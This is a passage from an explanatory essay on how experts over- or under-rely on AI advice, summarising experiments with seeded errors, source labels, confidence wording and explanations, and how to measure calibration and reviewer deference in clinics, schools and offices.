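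If reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, a team can also measure how they change their minds. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that a physician corrected after seeing the AI's advice, and a misleading rate, the share of initially right diagnoses that the physician changed to wrong ones. Correction rates ranged from 35% to 47% across physicians, so they left more than half of their initial mistakes uncorrected. Not all of this is under-reliance, because the AI will also have been wrong in some of those cases.

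But writing an answer down first may make people more inclined to defend it. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, people answered before seeing the AI's output, so the results may not apply to offices where people read the AI's draft first.

### The weight given to advice

Many expert judgements are numbers, such as a grade, a damages estimate or the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. A reviewer can then move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

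weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, though general practitioners in one study of AI cancer-risk scores moved 54% of the way.

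Whether a weight of 0.5 on the AI's advice is too much depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the expert. If their errors are independent, unbiased and equally large, 0.5 gives the best estimate on average. If the AI's typical error is instead half the size of the expert's, the best weight is 0.8, and an expert who uses 0.5 relies on the AI too little.

The measure is undefined when the reviewer's first estimate already matches the AI's. It can also go above 1 or below 0, and researchers often trim such results back into range, which hides the people who overshot or moved away from the advice. An alternative divides the size of the reviewer's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate, which always gives a figure between 0 and 1. But if the AI's estimate is 60%, it gives 0.75 both to a pathologist who moves from 40% to 55% and to one who overshoots from 40%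 to 70%.

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved their performance overall. Its estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew when they were short of time. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

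Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias. Their study appears to be the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. If so, the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not of the AI's wrong estimates. In the worked example, the 12 accepted errors are 6% of all outputs but 60% of the wrong ones. A reader who doesn't check the denominator could therefore take the same behaviour for either a minor nuisance or a serious failure.

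### Seeded errors

Real errors accumulate slowly. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a department has to determine the correct answer for about 400 outputs to collect 40 errors. If the error rate is 2%, it has to do this for 2,000. A quicker method is seeding, in which someone places known mistakes among real outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) measured how good and bad AI advice affected the decisions of 20 radiology residents. A language model wrote 15 breast-imaging cases, which two breast radiologists edited until they agreed on the findings and the right management. Each case had two versions, one with an AI cancer-risk estimate that fitted the experts' verdict and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each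 resident saw only one version of a case, so the researchers could compare residents who read the same findings with good or bad advice. Residents in their first three years chose the right management 77% of the time with good advice and 45% with bad advice. For those in years four and five, the figures were 91% and 89%.

A team can do much the same with its own closed cases, whose outcomes it knows. It changes one important detail, such as a dose or a contract's end date, and has a colleague confirm that a competent reviewer could find the error from the material provided. The errors should resemble those the AI makes. A risk estimate that is off by 40 points is probably easier to notice than a plausible summary that omits one old allergy, so a team that seeds only crude errors will overestimate how well it catches the AI's mistakes.

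The test also needs correct outputs, scored the same way, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. The seeded errors must also be rare, given Bainbridge's warning about artificially raised failure rates. Adding 40 of them to the 200 outputs in the example would raise the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 25%. To limit that share to 12%, the department would have to spread the 40 seeded errors over about 1,760 real outputs.

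Forty seeds give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 24 of 40, their measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Narrowing that range to 10 points either side takes about 90 seeds. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, a department needs about 80 seeds before the new procedure and 80 after it. For a rise from 60% to 70%, it needs about 350 each time. These figures assume that each seed is a separate piece of evidence, so the uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. The results also can't be used to rank individuals, since a reviewer who catches three of five seeds may be anything from poor to excellent.

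A seeded error in live work can cause the harm it is meant to measure. The safest option is a copy of a closed case that looks like part of the day's work but has no patient or client waiting on it. If a team does alter live outputs, someone outside the review team should keep a list of every seed, and the system should hold each seeded case after the reviewer signs it until the correct version is restored. The reviewer needs to learn of the seed within minutes, before mentioning the result to a colleague. At the end of each shift, someone should check that no seed is still open and that none has been copied into a letter, a summary or the data that the AI's developers use. Airport security software does something similar when it projects a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener as soon as they respond. An airport can hold the bag in the meantime, but a head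 scan for a patient who may need a clot-dissolving drug leaves no time for these safeguards, so nobody should seed errors in such scans.

Reviewers should know that seeding takes place, though not when. If they aren't told and discover a seed by accident, the team's loss of trust may outweigh the value of the test. False alarms have a downside too. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 31% of radiologists agreed that frequent false-positive alerts made them second-guess their own decisions.

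### Signs that call for a closer look

At first, most teams will have logs but no seeded errors or checked outcomes. Near-total agreement with the AI is a warning sign if the AI is known to be wrong more often than reviewers disagree with it. A team that accepts 99.5% of outputs from a system with a 10% error rate must be passing nearly all of its errors. If the system is right 99.5% of the time, the same agreement rate could result from either excellent reviewing or no reviewing.

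Review times are informative if someone first works out how long a real check takes. Ten seconds may be enough to check a date against a contract, but not to read all 40 pages of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each AI-written referral report. The short review time is less concerning because the specialists then saw the patient.

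Identical comments on different cases suggest that reviewers are pasting stock text, especially if the same comment appears on cases the AI got wrong. But the repetition may just as well be a harmless habit or text the software fills in. All of these signs are best used to choose which cases to check properly. They will become less useful once a team starts judging people by them, because reviewers can easily leave a file open longer or reword a comment.

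### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the published evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

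Qazi and colleagues found a smaller drop with language models in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The group given errors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, against 91% for the other group.

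All participants received sound advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than none.

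*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice from experience that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

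In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct effectiveness score was 50 out of 100. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47.

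Following the labels also reduced the evidence that could have shown they were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. The physician also could not easily rule out a difference between the groups, because with about 27 treated patients in one and 17 in the other, chance alone produces a gap of 14 points or more in their recovery rates about a third of the time. Someone who began by trusting the label therefore had some reason to keep trusting it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been reasonable for a disease nobody knew anything about. Deference in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because physicians left about 19 of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still gave the drug a score of 47.

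Physicians in the first experiment who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more than the other physicians did. This is another reason not to rely on questionnaires about trust.

Another experiment used advice that researchers had designed to do harm. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* on a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice steered them towards one, compared with 2.0% when it did not. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. Physicians therefore avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, even though almost none of them realised that anything was wrong with the source. A team that counts only rejected outputs could miss this, because its reviewers may reject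 a bad answer and still trust the system that produced it.

Doctors don't defer in every experiment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance grew with clinical experience, as it did among the radiology residents. Among the bail judges, by contrast, years of service didn't predict the quality of overrides. One possible reason is that a physician usually finds out what was wrong with a patient, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released.

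### Teams that gain from the AI

The question-answering teams in Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, got much closer to good reliance. In 24 matches, 23 experienced quiz players worked with AI teammates drawn from 16 systems. On questions where they could confer, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer. The teams did better than either humans or AI alone. They failed to take up a correct AI answer in 3.7% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.5%. When neither the humans nor the AIs had started with the right answer, the teams found it in 5.5% of cases.

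The teams' main weakness was false confirmation. When one AI agreed with the humans' wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right one about 60% of the time. Using the AIs' confidence scores to pick a side in a disagreement was little better than chance.

Gor and colleagues asked question writers to aim for items on which humans and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses, so the tournament was unusually favourable to teamwork. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, which left plenty of errors for humans to correct. Unlike many reviewers, the players also competed repeatedly for points and could see how their AI teammates were doing. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

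*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same experiments and attributes much of this result to designs that gave participants little chance to learn in which cases the AI was right.

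Pooled results for clinicians are mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies in which AI help raised the share of cancers found from 66% to 79% and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared from 82% to 87%, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. In an older randomised trial of GPT-4, described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians lost far more by not using its good answers than they could have lost by copying its bad ones.

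### From simulated cases to live work

Simulated cases can show that wrong advice changes decisions, but not how often it will do so in a particular office or how much harm will follow. In Qazi's trial, half of the advice the affected group received was wrong. If wrong advice always lowers accuracy by 28 points on the cases where it appears, an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases would lower average accuracy by about half a point, which its good advice could easily outweigh. But the drop per error might be larger when errors are rarer, because people who see fewer errors have fewer chances to become suspicious.

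Written cases also leave out most of what a doctor would use to catch a mistake, such as the patient's account or a colleague's doubts. On the other hand, participants in an experiment usually have nothing else to do, and it's hard to say which difference matters more. Other professions may differ too, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of copying in real clinics. Their chatbot interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China and wrote a referral report for the specialist, with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial randomised 2,069 patients of 111 specialists. Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot without staff help. The researchers also tested whether a classifier could identify, from the specialists' notes alone, which patients had used the chatbot. It did little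 better than guessing, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.57 (P = 0.81).

Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because copying leaves no trace in the notes if the chatbot usually suggests what a specialist would have written anyway. The reports and notes did match on about two-thirds of diagnoses. They openly conflicted on few, and the rest were missing from the notes. The trial reassuringly suggests that the chatbot did not cause wholesale changes in how specialists work, but the researchers planted no errors, so it can't show what specialists did with a wrong suggestion.

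Another live study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, did examine whether clinicians followed harmful advice, in primary care in Africa. Evaluators judged 115 of about 1,470 AI responses (8%) to contain potentially harmful advice. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, and didn't act on it in the other 48. They therefore appeared to follow 58% of the potentially harmful responses at least in part, close to the 60% in the worked example. Evaluators considered about two-thirds of the 115 to be minor concerns, and some clinicians might have made the same choice unaided. Still, this evidence comes from ordinary work with a real error rate, and it suggests that the problem found in planted-error experiments also occurs in practice.

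Such measurements remain uncommon. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 reports. Of these, 86% found some benefit from adding AI, but relatively few looked at patient outcomes or at whether clinicians' reliance matched the AI's accuracy.

### Loss of unaided skill

An expert's unaided accuracy can also change after AI is introduced. The fall in tumour detection that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After AI became routine, the rate in colonoscopies done without it was 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

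Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than an established effect because the study compared two periods, and something else, such as the patients or the doctors' workload, may have changed between them. A randomised comparison would be more convincing, but it would have to deny some doctors a tool that helps patients. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. For a gain that large, some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable, as long as the AI is always available and the doctor still notices when it fails.

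A single clinic would struggle to detect such a loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. Radiologists can instead reread the same archived scans every year with the AI switched off, so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison. This method works less well for colonoscopy, where finding an adenoma depends on how the doctor steers the instrument as well as on what they notice on the screen.

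## How an AI's stated authority produces deference

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice changes experts' decisions, but most can't show whether the experts responded to the advice itself or to where it came from. A pathologist who moves towards an AI's estimate of 60% might have moved just as far towards the same estimate from a colleague. To find out, researchers keep the advice the same and change one sign of authority at a time, such as its label, how confident it sounds, or the reasons and sources given with it.

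A sign of authority helps a reviewer find errors only if it appears more often on right outputs than on wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and sounds confident in 95% of the right ones. If it also sounds confident in 90% of the wrong ones, then 855 of its 945 confident answers are right, or 90.5%, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from the tone. If it sounds confident in only 30% of the wrong ones, 97% of its confident answers are right and 70 of its 115 hedged answers are wrong, so a reviewer with little time could check the hedged answers first.

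An "AI" label can't separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones because it appears on all of them. It is useful only to a reviewer who knows how well the system has done on similar questions.

### The "AI" label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of a mark's stated source on 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing whether each of its five parts was correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given that mark, and others read that an algorithmic grading system had.

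The 5 was always 3 points from the fair mark. For about half the teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Mark shown | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, algorithm's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
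|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differed by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both groups together did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

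Most of the problem remained without the AI label. Teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average, or 46% of the original error, even though the checklist gave them everything they needed to correct it. Under the AI label, 53% of the error remained. The largest gap in the experiment followed a colleague's lenient mark. Some of this may reflect what teachers thought the work deserved, because every teacher saw a suggested mark and nobody knows how they would have graded without one. Still, replacing a school's grading software with a second teacher would probably leave much of the problem in place.

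The label mattered only for harsh marks, and Goulas and colleagues think this is because teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After grading, teachers rated whoever had given the first mark on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. For lenient marks, lower ratings of the algorithm on all five qualities were associated with stricter correction. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence but don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

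The ratings don't fit this explanation very well. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both cases, and the harsh mark only narrowed the difference, so it's hard to see how perceived ability made them defer more to the algorithm. The ratings also came after the grading, and the online outlet Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well. So the experiment is good evidence that the label changed what teachers did with harsh marks, but much weaker evidence of why.

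The teachers' attitudes toward AI grading give another reason to distrust what reviewers say about themselves. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, but Megalokonomou said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that this distrust had not made them more vigilant.

The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology, but not on the others. Monash's announcement describes the younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the most likely to defer. The data don't fully support this, because the intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The results are too uncertain for a school to use in deciding who reviews AI marks.

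The task was deliberately easy. The fair mark was only one step away, so a failure to correct the suggested mark probably reflects reluctance to overrule the source more than difficulty in judging the work. But real grading involves ambiguous answers and many scripts, and nobody knows whether those conditions would strengthen or weaken the effect. Each teacher also graded only one labelled exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes. And because the suggested mark was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the label also makes teachers accept more of an AI's correct marks, a benefit that could outweigh the harm if the AI is usually right. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations and other cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

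*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacious arguments more than they bias language models' judgements. A label can also warn people about errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which researchers told one group of participants that the AI's advice could be wrong. Afterwards, 93% of that group said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the unwarned group, and the warned group picked up less of the AI's bias. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 20%), so the warning may have prompted more people to look for errors without much changing how common they thought errors were.

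### Claimed expertise

A human expert's credentials are evidence of expertise because they are hard to get and risky to fake. But anyone who sets up an AI assistant can tell it to answer as a senior tax lawyer, and it will adopt the vocabulary and confidence of one without knowing any more case law. The same model might appear as a "tax specialist" in one product and as a general assistant in another.

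Some specialist products have extra training or access to a legal database, which may well make them more accurate. Testing them on tax questions would show whether they are. A reviewer who judges by vocabulary will have trouble telling, because fluent use of technical terms is one of the main ways people recognise competence in each other, and a developer can produce it with one line of instructions. If Goulas and colleagues are right about harshness, a severe manner also makes an AI seem competent, and a developer can produce that just as easily.

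### Confident wording

Language models have tended to sound surer than they should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) described their reluctance to express uncertainty, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several later findings. Models favour decisiveness over expressing doubt and use few hedges such as "possibly". In one set of tests, their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Another study found them less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people probably need those explanations most.

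Readers can't easily judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate the chance that an answer was right from the explanation alone, and compared their estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. Each was scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75–78%, while people reading the default explanations scored about 59–60%. The explanations therefore left out most of the useful information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were likely to be wrong.

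In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues started explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged its reliability much better.

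But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you can't find a better one. An expert reviewer, who can open the file or look up the statute, should benefit more from the same warning.

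The models in that work are old, but the problem has lasted. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the figures should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how confidence was measured, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. A reviewer may therefore get a less inflated figure by asking a model about its draft as if someone else had written it, though even that figure can't be taken literally. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the figure mostly reflects how committed the model is to an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

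*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that tested how an AI's wording changes what people accept. In it, 404 online participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, four of which the AI got wrong. On those four, people without the AI were right 65% of the time, while people who saw its answers in unhedged wording were right 33% of the time. In a third group, some of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group got 73% of all eight questions right, compared with 64% for the group that saw only unhedged answers. The hedges undid most of the harm, but people with the hedged AI still did no better than people without it, who got 74% right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but it seems") had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

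Warren and colleagues' experiment shows that people also follow a certainty score that is unrelated to accuracy. They gave 208 online participants eight claims to check, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a certainty score. By design, right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have a high score. Participants still chose to use the verdict 63% of the time when the score was high and 47% when it was low. This was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the score was uninformative, and a higher score should normally indicate a more reliable verdict. But a vendor who adds a certainty score without checking it against outcomes will sway reviewers' decisions without a sound basis.

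### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it also makes the answer look better supported. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. They answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right on half of them. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. When Theta was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78%. That is a benefit, but Warren and colleagues count this experiment among those suggesting that explanations also increase over-reliance.

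The content of an explanation could be more useful than its presence. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Anyone who divided the two figures would have caught the mistake. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this, and none of its 12 right ones did. A contradiction was therefore a strong sign of error, but a reviewer who relied on contradictions alone would have missed the other nine wrong explanations.

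Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how sensible it seems to a reader, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For most reviewers, it matters more whether the reasons are true and support the answer. A lawyer, for example, can check an assistant's description of a cited clause by reading the clause, without knowing how the assistant found it. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to predict where the system will fail next, because invented reasons are a poor guide to that.

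An AI's citations signal authority until a reader opens them and can use them as evidence. In a smaller study that preceded the Theta experiment, participants overcame a wrong ChatGPT answer 11 times, and had checked its sources in 7 of those cases. Participants still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases in which they checked. In the Theta experiment, listing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

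Warren and colleagues suspect that much of this benefit came from the credibility of the sources listed. But it isn't obvious how an unopened link to a reputable website would make someone doubt a wrong answer, so more of the benefit may have come from the minority who clicked. All of the sources in that experiment were real and relevant. If an assistant invents a reference, or cites a real one that doesn't support its claim, a reviewer who never opens it will be reassured for no reason.

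People look at evidence far more often when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents in the same window as each claim, behind a click. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. These rates did not detectably differ whether participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation.

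Explanations reduced checking. Participants were 83% likely to open all the evidence without an explanation, but only 55–57% likely with one. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. None of this measurably increased reliance on wrong verdicts in this study, perhaps because most people still read something. An explanation could more easily replace the check in an office where the source is three clicks away in another system.

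These participants had an easier choice than most reviewers do. Instead of using the AI's verdict, they could choose to "do more research" without having to do it, whereas a caseworker would have to find the time. Participants also didn't know who had written the evidence, because the researchers had removed the names and told them to treat it as reasonably reliable. Some judged it by whether it contained statistics, which suggests that evidence can carry its own signs of authority, such as a precise figure from an unknown source.

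### What to ask of an assistant

A team that buys or configures an AI assistant can ask for several things that would bring its stated authority closer to its accuracy. The first is confidence that matches how often it is right. To check this, the team groups outputs by stated confidence, compares each group's stated confidence with the share that turned out right, and averages the differences:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |stated confidence − share right|.

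Suppose an assistant claims 95% confidence in 150 outputs and gets 135 (90%) right, and claims 70% confidence in another 50 and gets 30 (60%) right. Its calibration error is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25 percentage points.

An assistant that claimed 90% confidence in every output and was right 90% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer decide which outputs to check. The assistant in the example is a little overconfident, but its scores are more useful because 40% of its less confident outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of the others.

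An assistant should also state what it has not seen. A summary of a benefit claim might note that it covers the application form but not the medical report, or that two pages of the scan were unreadable. This helps the reviewer apply Lange's condition about evidence the AI plausibly did not consider. Sources should open at the passage that supports the claim, preferably next to the claim. The assistant shouldn't claim qualifications or experience, and the vendor should replace any specialist title with test results on that kind of work. When a reviewer objects, the assistant should change its answer only in response to a specific fact or argument, which it should name.

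AI developers have published norms for how their models should express confidence. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to admit uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. OpenAI takes a more practical approach in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, and asks them to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes unnecessary hedging a fault, but a lesser one than misplaced confidence.

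OpenAI and Anthropic give their models similar guidance on disagreement. OpenAI tells its models not to change their position solely to agree with the user. Anthropic considers it dishonest for Claude to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone, and wants it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Because Claude is meant to disagree with experts in such cases, it is more important for a reviewer to know how often it is right when it does.

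Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on what they believe. But it accepts that people may rely on an AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, without checking each claim, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. This is close to a definition of justified deference. OpenAI emphasises helping people make their own decisions, with the model as a partner in finding the truth. Anthropic also lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, though Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

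These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Tests published in 2026 found overconfidence, which suggests that models in general don't yet behave that way, so a team has to measure a model's calibration on the team's own work.

### When hedging backfires

The usual objection to having AI express more uncertainty is that people will ignore it or reject right answers because of it. If every output ends with advice to consult a professional, professionals will soon stop reading that advice. Some participants in the medical-question experiment thought the AI hedged to avoid liability, which is a good reason to disregard a hedge. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system.

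There is also evidence for the other half of the objection. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty for the model's whole answer, or for individual relations stated in it, made people less confident in their own final answers, but the drop was not detectably larger when the model was wrong than when it was right.

In the medical-question experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 44% when the same AI didn't hedge. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. These results suggest that if an AI hedges right and wrong answers equally often, first-person hedging improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. The impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong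 and lowered it by nearly 12 when the AI was right, so the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time. Most systems that experts now use for routine work should have error rates well below both figures, so adding caveats to their outputs indiscriminately would probably make final decisions worse.

Hedging selectively answers the objection. If the AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 answers hedges 5% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, it hedges 115 answers, of which 61% are wrong. If people responded as they did to the first-person hedge, their accuracy on those answers would rise by about 4 percentage points. If the AI instead spread its hedges evenly across right and wrong answers, only 10% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and accuracy on them would fall by about 2 points. These accuracy estimates are based on laypeople using an AI that was wrong half the time,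 so their direction is more reliable than their size.

Specific hedges should also work better than general ones. A lawyer who reads "I found no notice period, but the scan of page 31 is unreadable" knows which page to check, while "This may contain errors" doesn't identify anything to check. The specific hedge changes from one contract to the next, so it can't become a habit in the same way.

Selective hedging gets harder as AI improves. If the AI were right on 980 of 1,000 answers and hedged at the same rates, it would hedge 49 right answers and 14 wrong ones. About 22% of its hedged answers would be wrong, below the 26% break-even point, so readers who merely became more doubtful when it hedged would do slightly worse than if it had never hedged. A reviewer who instead checked every hedged answer would have to open 63 of the 1,000 outputs and could find 14 of the 20 errors.

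## Who has to give reasons when expert and AI disagree

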